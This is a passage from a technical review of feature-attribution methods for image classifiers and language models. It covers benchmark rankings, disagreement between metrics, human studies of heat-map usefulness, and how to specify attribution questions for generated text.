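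Gevaert and colleagues computed their correlations across images, for one attribution method at a time, so a high correlation is not a reason to drop a metric from a comparison of methods. Suppose that method A scores d + 1 on the first metric and d on the second, where d depends on the image, and that method B scores d and d + 1. For each method the two metrics correlate perfectly, yet A always scores higher on the first metric and B on the second. The high correlations are therefore compatible with the results of Meta-Rank, where the two removal orders never agreed strongly, and of Picard and colleagues, whose method ranking varied widely with the replacement value.

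Gevaert and colleagues also compared DeepLIFT, which measures how a network's activity differs from its activity at a reference input, with DeepSHAP, which averages DeepLIFT over several references and takes more computation. DeepSHAP did better on 60% to 80% of ImageNet images by most metrics, but DeepLIFT did better on most images of handwritten digits by almost every metric. The two datasets were tested with different networks, so either the dataset or the network could have caused the reversal.

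The comparison of handwritten digits with small pictures of clothing is better controlled, because the classifiers for both datasets had the same small architecture. Most methods beat random scores on nearly every metric for digits, but SmoothGrad, Guided Backprop and the methods related to Grad-CAM did clearly worse than the others on clothing.

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (Klein, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) presents LATEC, the largest of the three benchmarks. LATEC evaluates 17 methods with 20 metrics: 11 for faithfulness, 6 for robustness to small changes in the input, and 3 for complexity, meaning how widely the attribution scores spread over the input. It uses three datasets and three architectures for each kind of input: photographs, three-dimensional medical scans, and point clouds, which describe an object as a set of points in space.

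Klein and colleagues report that method rankings mostly held across datasets and architectures within one kind of input. Two exceptions were Grad-CAM and its relatives, whose ranks depended on the architecture, and LRP, which ranked differently on convolutional networks and transformers. Rankings did not hold across kinds of input. LIME had the worst average faithfulness rank on photographs (14.7 out of 17) and the best on point clouds (5.2 out of 14). Klein and colleagues recommend Expected Gradients, a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, as a first choice because it "consistently" ranks near the top. But its average faithfulness rank on point clouds was only 8.0 out of 14.

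Rankings mostly transfer between datasets and architectures in LATEC, more so than in Meta-Rank. LATEC includes methods such as LIME and KernelSHAP, which do badly on almost every test with photographs and so stay near the bottom of the rankings. Meta-Rank compares eight related methods, so small changes in performance can reorder them.

The metrics in LATEC often disagreed about the same method. For each method, Klein and colleagues tested whether its ranks varied less across metrics than random ranks would. The ranks passed this test in most cases for KernelSHAP, DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients, but in only about 27% of cases for DeepLIFT and three other methods. Random ranks would pass 10% of the time, so the metrics agreed somewhat even on those four methods.

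Agreement between metrics does not show that they are right. The three complexity metrics agreed almost completely, and all three rated Grad-CAM's maps as more complex than LRP's. Klein and colleagues distrust this result because the Grad-CAM maps look less noisy to them. All three metrics treat each pixel separately, so they rate a few scattered pixels as less complex than one compact region.

### When the methods disagree with each other

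Benchmarks compare methods by their results on a test, but users more often notice that two methods rank the features of one input differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 had often run into this. They then defined six measures of agreement between two attributions. Four look at the k features with the largest scores:

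- feature agreement: the share of these features that both methods pick
- rank agreement: the share that both pick and put in the same position
- sign agreement: the share that both pick and give the same sign
- signed rank agreement: the share that match in both position and sign

The other two compare how both methods order any set of features the user chooses. One uses Spearman's correlation, and the other uses the share of feature pairs that they put in the same order.

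Some of these measures are hard to interpret without knowing what random rankings would score. For a dataset on criminal defendants with seven features, the researchers compared the top five. Any two sets of five features out of seven share at least three, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6, and random rankings would average 0.71. For news texts, they compared the top 11 of about 44 words. Rank agreement was mostly below 0.1, which they describe as severe disagreement, but random rankings would average about 0.02.

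Krishna and colleagues applied six methods to data on defendants, loans, news texts and photographs. On the tabular data, the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Integrated Gradients agreed strongly with the gradient multiplied by the input. Both methods in the first pair disagreed strongly with both in the second. On photographs, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001 when the features were pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored larger patches, had a correlation of 0.90.

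One reply is that methods need not agree if they measure different things. The tabular results fit this reply well, because the gradient and SmoothGrad give rates of change, while the other two methods scale such rates by the size of the feature. In the earlier linear example, x1 + 3·x2 at (5, 1), the gradient and SmoothGrad return (1, 3), and the other two return (5, 3) from a baseline of zero. The two groups rank the features in opposite orders, though all the scores are correct.

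Twenty-four of the data scientists said that scores from different methods are not directly comparable, but they expected the methods to agree on the most important features and their order. The linear example shows that this expectation is mistaken, since changing the units can also change the order.

Krishna and colleagues suggest that disagreement may grow with the model's complexity because it becomes harder for each method to find "the true explanation". That assumes there is only one, and they also found disagreement for logistic regression, a simple model. Methods may instead disagree because they answer different questions, but that does not justify disagreement between two methods that are supposed to estimate the same quantity. It also doesn't help users who don't know which question each method answers. When Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting attributions and asked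 which they would rely on, 86% of the responses gave an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or no way to decide.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that attribution methods disagree less. The developer sets how much weight agreement gets during training. This could make a model easier to describe, but it does not help with a model already in use. Agreement between methods would also not show that their scores answer the user's question.

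### Counting only unchanged predictions

Benchmarks of robustness change an input slightly and measure how much the attribution changes. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026) point out in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* that most of them do not check whether the prediction also changed. If a network predicts "cat" for the original input and "dog" for the changed one, the first attribution map explains the cat score and the second explains the dog score. A good method should return different maps in this case, but a robustness metric would penalise it for doing so.

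They altered about 70,000 images in five ways and kept only the pairs whose predicted class stayed the same. The table gives the average share of pairs kept.

| Change to the image | Pairs kept |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 34.5% |
| Rotation by 15° | 30.9% |
| JPEG compression | 1.0% |
| Brightness raised by half | 0.8% |
| Shift by 20 pixels | 0.1% |

On these figures, a benchmark without the filter would mostly compare explanations of different predictions. But the figures probably exaggerate the problem, because two of the three datasets were unlike the networks' training data and the researchers did not train the networks further on them. The figures are also inconsistent, since the researchers report that 63.3% of the ImageNet pairs passed the filter on average, but the highest rates they give for the five changes average only 41%.

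The filter is sensible, but the paper reports no stability scores without it, so readers cannot tell whether filtering changes the ranking of methods. Researchers could instead keep every pair and explain the score for the original class in both images. As Ju and colleagues objected, an unchanged class is weak evidence that the network processed the two images in the same way.

For the pairs they kept, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar compared the two maps in three ways and averaged the results. The rank correlation is rescaled so that 0.5 means no correlation. These are the results for ImageNet:

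| Method | Structural similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 100 values | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 |

The order of the averages was the same on all three datasets, with LIME last. On each dataset, however, LIME came second on the overlap of the top 100 values, so someone who looks only at the most highlighted pixels would have reason to prefer it to Integrated Gradients.

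Grad-CAM's lead is partly due to its coarse maps. Its grid has 7 × 7 cells on an image 224 pixels wide, so a shift of 20 pixels is smaller than one cell. The benchmark also compares the maps for the original and altered images at fixed positions. When an object rotates, an accurate map should rotate with it, but this comparison counts that as instability. A method that returned the same map for every image would get a perfect score. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar stress that a stable attribution may still be wrong.

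### Noise or a different measurement

Two metrics may rank methods differently because they measure different properties or because one of them is noisy. A low correlation does not distinguish these explanations. In the standard model of measurement error,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r1·r2),

where r1 and r2 are the correlations between repeated runs of each metric. If both are 0.5, two metrics that measure exactly the same property will have a correlation of only 0.5.

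The metric Sensitivity-n removes random sets of n pixels from an image and checks whether the change in the classifier's output matches the total attribution score of those pixels. To measure the noise in this metric, Gevaert and colleagues ran it 100 times on each of 256 images and compared the variance between runs on the same image with the variance of all the measurements. On large images, noise accounted for much more of the variance when the metric removed individual pixels than when it removed whole segments. Noise may therefore explain some of the weak correlations between the pixel version and other metrics.

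A deletion test with a fixed replacement colour gives the same result every time for the same map, so repeating it is uninformative. The uncertainty comes from the choice of images and the training of the network. Researchers can estimate the first by ranking the methods on two random halves of the images, and the second by training several networks that differ only in their random seed, as Bilodeau and colleagues did. If the rankings agree across halves and seeds but differ between metrics, the metrics measure different things.

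LATEC follows part of this design by applying all its metrics to the same networks and images. However, it uses only 50 scores for each combination of method, metric, dataset and architecture, and a second set of images would show how much of the disagreement is due to sampling. Krishna and colleagues used enough samples for LIME and KernelSHAP to stabilize, so too few samples are unlikely to explain the disagreement they found between methods.

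None of these designs shows which metric is right, because that requires a model whose correct attributions are known, such as the hand-built networks of Zhang and colleagues.

### What an average rank estimates

The usual remedy for conflicting rankings is to average them. Klein and colleagues average each method's ranks over the metrics for one criterion, and also report how much those ranks vary. Duan and colleagues instead count how often each method beats each other method. If method p beats method q in a share P of the settings, they require the final scores κ to satisfy

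κp − κq = log(P / (1 − P)).

With eight methods, this gives 28 equations for eight scores. The gradient multiplied by the input comes first with 2.32, Integrated Gradients second with 2.07, and an older method called Deconvolution last with −3.97. The 0.25 gap between the top two corresponds to the first winning 56% of the settings, so the leaderboard is little help in choosing between them, but it does give a good reason to avoid Deconvolution.

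An average rank estimates how a method would rank in a setting drawn at random from the benchmark. In Meta-Rank, 10 of the 26 settings use satellite photographs and only 6 use ImageNet, and half of all settings remove the least relevant pixels first. Few users need a method for that mix of settings. A hospital with one network and one kind of scan needs to know which method works best for that combination, and a high average rank is good evidence of that only if the rankings vary little between settings.

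Averages can also hide opposite results. In LATEC's tests on photographs, DeepLIFT and LRP Attention, a version of LRP for transformers, both have an average faithfulness rank of about 7.5 out of 17. DeepLIFT came sixth or seventh on 6 of the 11 metrics. LRP Attention came first on three metrics and sixteenth or seventeenth on three others, so its ranks varied more than random ranks would. Two of these metrics remove image regions in order of their scores. LRP Attention came first on the one that replaces square patches with random noise and sixteenth on the one that replaces irregular segments with the average colour.

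A method's average rank also depends on which metrics are included. For medical scans, three of LATEC's faithfulness metrics give the same ranking of all 17 methods. That ranking largely follows the order in which the paper lists the methods, which suggests that these metrics may have produced ties. LRP Attention ranks ahead of Expected Gradients when all 11 metrics are averaged (6.2 versus 7.0), but behind it when those three are left out (8.1 versus 5.5).

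Adding other methods can have the same effect. If A beats B on two metrics and B beats A on a third, A's average rank is 1.33 and B's is 1.67 when only these two are compared. Adding three methods that rank below both on the first two metrics, but between them on the third, changes A's ranks to 1, 1 and 5. A's average is then 2.33, while B's is still 1.67, so B leads even though neither method's scores have changed.

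Duan and colleagues hope that a wider range of settings will largely cancel the errors caused by replacing pixels. Averaging cancels errors in different directions, but all 26 of their settings remove pixels, so any advantage that removal gives to one kind of map would remain in the average.

Averaging is reasonable when the rankings differ mainly because of noise, or when nobody knows who the users will be. Developers of a software library, for example, must choose a default method for people with many different models. It also makes sense to average one well-chosen metric over many images from the user's own data.

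Users who know their question do better to choose a metric that fits it. *Ranking XAI Methods for Head and Neck Cancer Outcome Prediction* (2026) partly allows this by averaging ranks separately for faithfulness, robustness, complexity and plausibility. It favors methods that rank high on both faithfulness and plausibility. That preference suits a clinic that wants maps its doctors will accept, but it would suit an auditor less well, because an accurate map of a network that relies on a hospital tag would look implausible and score lower.

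Gevaert and colleagues advise users to test methods on their own data. If the intended use does not determine which metrics to run, they suggest a small pilot study. The user keeps the metrics that rank the methods consistently from image to image, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, and drops those that largely repeat another metric. This can reduce noise and save time, but a consistent metric can still be irrelevant to the user's question. On ImageNet, the procedure narrowed the choice to DeepSHAP and Grad-CAM. Some of the remaining metrics ranked DeepSHAP higher and others Grad-CAM, so the user would still have to decide which metrics mattered.

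## Whether attributions help people, and whether metrics predict it

The benchmarks above score attributions without having people use them. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) had 320 lay users and 11 experts judge whether an image classifier had labelled photographs correctly, with or without an explanation. Which explanation worked best depended on whether the photographs showed everyday objects or dog breeds.

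### Judging a classifier's labels

The classifier was a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet. Every user saw a photograph, the predicted label and the classifier's confidence in it, and answered yes or no. One group saw nothing else. Each of the other groups also saw one of these:

- a Grad-CAM heat map
- an Extremal Perturbation heat map, which marks the small set of pixels that gives the predicted class the highest score
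- a salient-object map, from a separate network that marks the most prominent object and ignores the classifier
- nearest neighbours, the three training images of the predicted class that the classifier represents most similarly to the photograph

Nguyen and colleagues also tried the gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP in a pilot study, but dropped them because the maps looked too noisy to be useful. The results therefore provide little evidence about the methods that most of the theory is about.

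One experiment used all of ImageNet and the other used Stanford Dogs, a subset with 120 breeds. In each, a third of the photographs were natural and correctly labelled, a third were natural and mislabelled, and a third were adversarial, meaning that the researchers had altered the pixels slightly to make the classifier fail. Each user answered 30 test questions, and at least 30 people used each kind of explanation. The table gives their average accuracy.

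| Shown with the label | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Salient-object map | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.08% | 57.20% |

Extremal Perturbation was the best of the three heat maps on ImageNet and the worst on dogs, but only the dog result has statistical support. On dogs, its users did significantly worse than those who saw only the confidence score and those who saw the salient-object map. On ImageNet, the three heat maps did not differ significantly, and Extremal Perturbation's lead of 1.4 points over confidence alone is smaller than its standard error of about 1.9 points.

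The nearest-neighbour results are firmer evidence that the ranking of methods depends on the task. Users of nearest neighbours did significantly better than users of the salient-object map on ImageNet (p < 0.035) and significantly worse on dogs (p < 0.024). With five groups, each experiment allows ten pairwise comparisons, so p-values close to these limits would be only moderate evidence.

The dog task was very hard. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, so someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, which is higher than any group scored.

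The experts, who were doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers in machine learning and computer vision, judged ImageNet photographs. The six who saw nearest neighbours averaged 76.67%, and the five who saw Grad-CAM maps averaged 68.00%. Nguyen and colleagues call this difference significant in their introduction but report no test of it. A t-test on the published averages and standard deviations gives a p-value of about 0.09. The experts also scored lower with Grad-CAM than lay users did, so the gap may reflect which five people took part.

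### Weighting the answers by how common the images are

Classifiers are usually right, so a test in which two thirds of the labels are wrong does not represent ordinary use. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also estimated people's accuracy on the natural photographs in their original proportions. They had sorted these photographs into six bins of 50, by whether the label was right and whether the classifier's confidence was low, medium or high. They weighted the accuracy in each bin by the bin's share of the original dataset.

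For dogs, this moves nearest neighbours from fourth of five in the table to first, with 82.88%, because 70.93% of the weight falls on a single bin, the correct labels with high confidence. In that bin, people were right 97.46% of the time with nearest neighbours and 86.67% with the confidence score alone. This gap of 10.8 points adds about 7.7 points to the weighted average, but only 1.2 points to an average over all 450 test photographs.

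Nguyen and colleagues compare people with a program that accepts a label whenever the classifier's confidence exceeds a fixed threshold. On dogs, the program scored 81.14%, better than people who saw only the confidence score or a heat map. On ImageNet, the program scored 80.79%. People who saw only the confidence score beat it by 4 points, and the best heat maps about doubled that lead. Heat maps had added at most 1.4 points on the unweighted ImageNet test.

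The weighted figures are imprecise. Only about two users saw each photograph with each kind of explanation, so most of the weighted score for dogs depends on about 100 answers. The 1.7-point lead of nearest neighbours over the program could easily be chance.

Adversarial images have no natural frequency, so they should not be included in these averages. Nearest neighbours helped most on adversarial ImageNet photographs, and the confidence score alone was best on adversarial dog images. The comparison exaggerates how much people add, because Nguyen and colleagues assume that the program would get every adversarial image wrong. The classifier had low confidence in a third of them, and the threshold would have rejected those.

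### Agreement and discernment

An explanation can help people tell right labels from wrong ones, or it can make them more willing to accept any label. We can separate these two effects using the study's results for natural photographs, which were taken in equal numbers from each bin.

| Share of labels accepted | ImageNet, right | ImageNet, wrong | Gap | Dogs, right | Dogs, wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
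| Confidence only | 85.6% | 39.2% | 46.4 | 75.1% | 58.3% | 16.8 |
| Grad-CAM | 89.1% | 40.6% | 48.5 | 77.8% | 60.5% | 17.3 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 86.7% | 39.7% | 47.0 | 79.0% | 67.5% | 11.5 |
| Salient-object map | 83.8% | 39.6% | 44.2 | 71.2% | 53.8% | 17.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 89.3% | 36.7% | 52.6 | 79.6% | 67.0% | 12.6 |

On ImageNet, nearest neighbours led people to accept more of the right labels and fewer of the wrong ones. On dog images, nearest neighbours and Extremal Perturbation mainly made people more likely to accept a label, whether it was right or wrong. Extremal Perturbation raised acceptance by 4 points for right labels and 9 points for wrong ones. An explanation with this effect looks helpful when the classifier is usually right and harmful when it is usually wrong, so its measured benefit depends heavily on how right and wrong labels are weighted.

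The heat maps often marked a large part of the dog's body without showing what distinguished its breed. Nearest neighbours had a similar problem, since a lay user who cannot tell two breeds apart will find three photographs of the wrong breed convincing. With everyday objects, the three nearest neighbours often made a mistake obvious.

People shown the salient-object map, which contains no information about the classifier, distinguished correct from incorrect dog labels as well as people shown Grad-CAM did. We therefore can't credit Grad-CAM's result on dogs to the information it gave about the classifier.

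*HIVE* (2021) reached a similar conclusion from studies with nearly 1,000 participants and four kinds of visual explanation, including Grad-CAM. The explanations increased people's trust even in incorrect predictions, and were too similar for correct and incorrect predictions for people to tell which predictions were correct.

### Localisation metrics

Researchers often evaluate heat maps by comparing them with a box that a person has drawn around the object. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether three such metrics predict how well people do:

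- The pointing game counts a hit if the map's highest value lies inside the box, with a small tolerance.
- Intersection over union (IoU) keeps only the map's values above a threshold. It divides the area shared by this region and the box by the total area that the two cover.
- Weakly supervised localisation draws a new box around the thresholded region and counts the map as correct if the IoU of the two boxes exceeds 0.5.

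They computed these scores for the Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation maps of the 150 natural, correctly labelled photographs in each experiment, and correlated them with people's accuracy on the same photographs. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.22 for IoU, 0.21 for the pointing game and 0.15 for weakly supervised localisation. All the others were between −0.12 and 0.07. People often answered correctly even when the map barely overlapped the object, presumably because they could recognise the object themselves.

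Each photograph's accuracy is based on only about two users, so chance affects it heavily and weakens any correlation. Suppose the true probability of a right answer averages 89% across photographs, with a standard deviation of 10 points. With two answers per photograph, a true correlation of 0.5 would then appear as about 0.2. The small positive values for Grad-CAM on ImageNet are therefore compatible with a moderate relationship, and the values near zero are weaker evidence against such a relationship than they seem.

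The correlations also cover only photographs with correct labels, so the right answer was always "yes". They can therefore show whether people accepted labels more often when the maps were well placed, but not whether such maps help people catch mistakes, which is the task they need the most help with.

We also can't infer from the correlations whether the method that scores best on a benchmark is the best one for users. The correlations compare photographs within one method, whereas a benchmark compares methods, and with two methods there is only one difference to compare. A metric could fail to predict which photographs people find easy and still give the more helpful method a higher score, or the reverse.

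Localisation metrics also measure faithfulness poorly. If a network recognises huskies by the snow, an accurate map would highlight the snow rather than the area inside the box around the dog, and so would score badly. Nguyen and colleagues did not test deletion or other removal metrics, so their correlations don't show whether those metrics do better.

### Predicting the classifier's output

In other studies, people answer questions about the classifier instead of the photograph. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), participants studied a network's predictions with or without heat maps, then predicted its output for new images without maps. The researchers divided the accuracy of participants who had trained with maps by that of participants who had trained without them, and averaged this ratio over three rounds of training. A score above 1 means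 that the maps helped.

In the first of three tasks, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, a network distinguished two families of plants by their leaves, which few lay people can do. In the third, a network often confused red foxes with kit foxes.

| Method | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
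| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

An asterisk marks a significant improvement over training without maps. Occlusion scores a region by covering it. The gradient was among the worst methods for huskies and wolves but tied for best for leaves, where the methods differed little. No method helped with foxes.

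Colin and colleagues also compared these scores with deletion scores. They found at most a weak relationship, possibly a negative one, and some of the methods that did best on deletion were among the least useful to people. They suggest that the maps failed on the foxes because a heat map shows which regions a network uses but not which features within them. Marking the snow is enough to reveal that a network uses snow, but marking the ears of both foxes does not reveal which difference between the ears matters. Across the three tasks, maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This fits the explanation, but the maps failed on only one task and could have failed there for another reason.

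An earlier study of LRP heat maps, *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020), found a similar limit. Participants learned about some features the network was sensitive to, but the maps helped them very little in predicting its output for new images.

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared Grad-CAM, Guided Backprop and LIME. Participants, all graduates in information technology, looked at heat maps for three images of a class. They then estimated how often a ResNet-50 classified that class correctly and predicted which of six more images it would get right. With Grad-CAM, the estimates were off by 18 percentage points on average, significantly less than with Guided Backprop (20) or LIME (21). Participants misjudged 37% of the individual images with Grad-CAM, 39% with Guided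 Backprop and 40% with LIME, but only the difference between Grad-CAM and LIME was significant. Every group saw heat maps, so we can't tell whether any of the methods helped.

Guided Backprop, which earlier experiments found to behave partly like an edge detector, came first on four of the seven metrics that Kares and colleagues computed. One of these was a version of the pointing game that measures the share of the map's total attribution inside the box. Grad-CAM came last on this metric, with 39%, although it was the most useful to people.

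Within either Grad-CAM or Guided Backprop, however, people estimated the network's accuracy better when the maps lay more inside the box. The metric was therefore informative about which maps from one method were helpful, but using it to choose between methods would have led to the wrong choice. Even the result within a method is uncertain, because it comes from only 12 classes. The statistical analysis allows for differences between participants but not between classes, which probably makes the result look more certain than it is. A class that the network recognises easily might have both well-placed maps and an accuracy that people guess easily.

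The way the maps looked may also have favoured Grad-CAM. Its maps overlaid colours on the photograph, LIME's showed the photograph only faintly, and Guided Backprop's did not show it at all. The original photograph appeared above every map, which reduces this advantage but does not remove it.

The human studies do not support a fixed ranking of methods. Grad-CAM was the best method for huskies and wolves and in the study by Kares and colleagues, but it was unremarkable for leaves and no better than a confidence score in the unweighted results of Nguyen and colleagues. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people used two kinds of saliency map to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a network. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Whenever one kind of map conveyed the right concept, the other conveyed the wrong one.

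Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of heat maps for images and found that the task mattered more than the method. Heat maps often helped people detect that a network relied on the wrong feature, although the study of hospital tags and other spurious signals showed that this help can be limited. Heat maps rarely helped people classify images. Of the 47 studies with a comparison group that saw no explanation, 55% reported a benefit, 70% reported no effect and 30% reported harm. These percentages add up to more than 100 because a study could report more than one result, and they don't reflect the size of the effects.

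### Changing how correct a map is

Different attribution methods produce maps that differ in appearance as well as accuracy, so comparing methods cannot show that accuracy itself matters to people. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied only the accuracy of the maps. They generated randomly shaped curves and added a peak or a valley to each one to determine its class. Random bumps of similar size made this feature hard to find without help. A heat map marked where to look but not whether to look for a peak or a valley.

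The researchers shifted the marked region so that it covered 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the true one. The 200 participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the class of 20 more.

| Overlap with the true region | Average accuracy | Participants who described the rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

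Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Baer and colleagues interpret the results as evidence of a threshold below which further errors make no difference. But the results could also reflect a steady decline that levels off once accuracy reaches chance, since the estimated drops in accuracy from 100% to 85% overlap and from 85% to 70% are similar.

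The experiment shows that correctness can matter a great deal when people have no other information. This helps explain the weak correlations in ImageNet studies, where people can recognise objects such as a lorikeet without a heat map. The artificial setting limits the result, because it had no trained network and the maps were wrong in only one way. Real methods may miss parts of a feature or scatter their scores, which could affect people differently.

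Correct maps did not guarantee success either. Of the 51 people with perfect overlap, 28 predicted fewer than 16 of the 20 curves correctly. Of the other 23, only 12 could describe the rule.

### Text and tables

Nguyen and colleagues cite several studies in which attributions improved people's decisions about text or tabular data. Attributions helped people assign books to categories, judge whether film reviews were positive, detect fake reviews, and predict from medical records which patients were at risk of low blood oxygen. Estimating house prices was an exception, since attributions made little difference and sometimes made people less accurate.

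These results show that attributions are sometimes useful to people, and suggest that the limit Colin and colleagues describe may be specific to images. A highlighted word such as "dreadful" shows where the evidence is and what it is, and a high score for a patient's blood pressure identifies the relevant variable. A highlighted patch of fur shows where the evidence is, but not what it is, to someone who does not know the breeds.

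But part of the improvement with text may come from users agreeing with the model more often. Nguyen and colleagues report that Bansal and colleagues found explanations made users more likely to accept a model's answers, whether or not the answers were correct. If the model is more accurate than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy. A fair test would therefore report how often users accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, as in the table for ImageNet and dogs.

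### Is usefulness the right criterion?

Colin and colleagues argue that explanations should ultimately be judged by how useful they are. A list of all a network's weights would be faithful, but nobody could use it to predict the network's behaviour. A simple explanation can be easy to follow but wrong. Testing whether people can use an explanation to predict the network's output penalises both faults. Neither a removal test nor a satisfaction survey penalises both.

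The objection to judging explanations by their usefulness is that usefulness depends both on what an explanation reveals about the model and on how people react to it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system whose random highlights would help users but reveal nothing about its reasoning. Conversely, many of Baer and colleagues' participants failed even with entirely correct maps. A developer therefore cannot tell from a low usefulness score whether to fix the attribution method or the presentation of its results.

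This objection is more serious for some study designs than others. In the task of Nguyen and colleagues, a map that only makes people accept more labels raises their accuracy if most of the labels are right and lowers it if most are wrong. Colin and colleagues guard against this by asking people to predict the network's output, whether or not it is correct, and by hiding the maps during the test. They also gave one group maps that highlighted visually striking areas regardless of the network. For huskies and wolves, this group did slightly worse than people who had no maps, so the benefit of Grad-CAM there came from information about the network rather than from just seeing a highlighted image.

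Asking people whether an explanation helped them cannot replace these controls. Participants in the study by Kares and colleagues were about equally satisfied with all three methods. In Baer and colleagues' study, participants were close to guessing at 55% overlap, yet 37% of them said they understood how the AI worked.

Usefulness seems the right criterion for deciding whether to show attributions to a particular group of people for a particular task, but it is the wrong one for deciding whether a network uses a hospital tag, because that does not depend on who is looking at the map. Even when usefulness is the right criterion, average accuracy can hide a trade-off. Müller describes a medical study in which heat maps helped doctors recognise a disease when it was present but led them to diagnose it in healthy patients. The effect of those maps on overall accuracy depends on how many of the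 patients are ill, and a clinic deciding whether to use them would also need to weigh the harm of a missed diagnosis against the harm of a false one.

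## Generated text: what must be specified before a score has a meaning

A classifier makes one prediction for each input. A language model that writes from left to right makes one for every token (a word or part of a word) that it generates. If x is the prompt and y1, …, yT are the generated tokens, the probability of the whole text is

p(y1, …, yT | x) = p(y1 | x) · p(y2 | x, y1) · … · p(yT | x, y1, …, yT−1).

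Each factor is an ordinary classification over the vocabulary, so any of the earlier attribution methods can explain it. But explaining every factor produces T lists of scores instead of one. Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023), in *Inseq*, describe these lists as a matrix of input tokens against generated tokens. The lists get longer as the text does, because each prediction also takes the tokens generated so far, called the generated prefix, as input.

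Suppose the prompt is *Translate to French: "The dog is black."* and the model writes *Le chien est noir.* An explanation could attribute "noir" to "black", which supplies the meaning, or to "Le chien est", after which an adjective is likely. Nguyen argues that both attributions can be correct, and that the scores have no fixed meaning until the analyst specifies what they are meant to explain.

### Five things to specify

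Nguyen proposes stating the question as an Attribution Contract with five elements, whose initials spell SCOPE:

- Score: the number to explain, such as the logit or the log-probability of a token.
- Conditioning: what the analyst holds fixed. A fixed token stays in the model's input at its actual value, but the attribution method never alters it and gives it no score.
- Output: the token, passage or intermediate state to explain.
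- Process: how the model generates text, for example from left to right.
- Eligible features: the parts of the input that can receive attribution.

For models that write from left to right, Nguyen describes three common settings.

| Setting | Output | Held fixed | Eligible | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | "noir" | nothing | prompt and "Le chien est" | Which earlier tokens helped the model predict "noir"? |
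| Prompt-conditioned | "noir" | "Le chien est" | prompt | Given "Le chien est", which prompt tokens helped? |
| Span-level | "Le chien est noir" | the whole translation | prompt | Which prompt tokens made this translation likely? |

In Nguyen's illustration, Integrated Gradients puts most of the attribution on "Le chien est" in the local setting and on "black" in the prompt-conditioned one.

The span-level score is the log-probability of the whole translation, which is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. For a linear method, the span-level attribution is therefore the sum of the prompt-conditioned attributions, and opposite effects can cancel. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. The prompt describes Dave, a lawyer in Palm Coast, Florida, and the completion lists his interests as golf, hiking and cooking. The city's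 Shapley values are 1.08 for golf, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. The city ranks first of five features for golf alone, but its total over the three interests is −0.07, the smallest in magnitude, and Dave's occupation ranks first with 0.59.

Holding the prefix fixed is also different from computing its scores and then ignoring them. Let a and b stand for two prompt tokens and c for the prefix, and let

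f(a, b, c) = a·c + 0.6·b,

with all three at 1 and a baseline of 0. If all three are eligible, Integrated Gradients gives a and c 0.5 each and b 0.6, so b is the top prompt token. If the analyst holds c at 1 throughout, a scores 1 and b still scores 0.6, so a comes first. Deleting the score for c from the first result would have left b on top.

The distinction matters for methods that change several features together, such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP. It doesn't affect the plain gradient or a method that removes one token at a time, because these keep the prefix at its actual value when they test a prompt token. In the example, both assign a score of 1 to a and 0.6 to b, whether or not c is eligible.

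### Models that do not write from left to right

A diffusion language model starts from a noisy or fully masked text and refines it over many steps. A masked diffusion model can fill in the positions in any order, so there is no next token to explain. Nguyen again describes three settings, using a model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris":

- State-level: explain a partly finished text by the prompt and the states that came before it.
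- Denoising-stage: find the step that did most to commit the model to "Paris" instead of another capital. The steps themselves receive the scores, so the analyst disturbs one step and measures the change in the final text's log-probability.
- Prompt-to-output: find the prompt tokens, such as "France" or "capital", that explain the final text.

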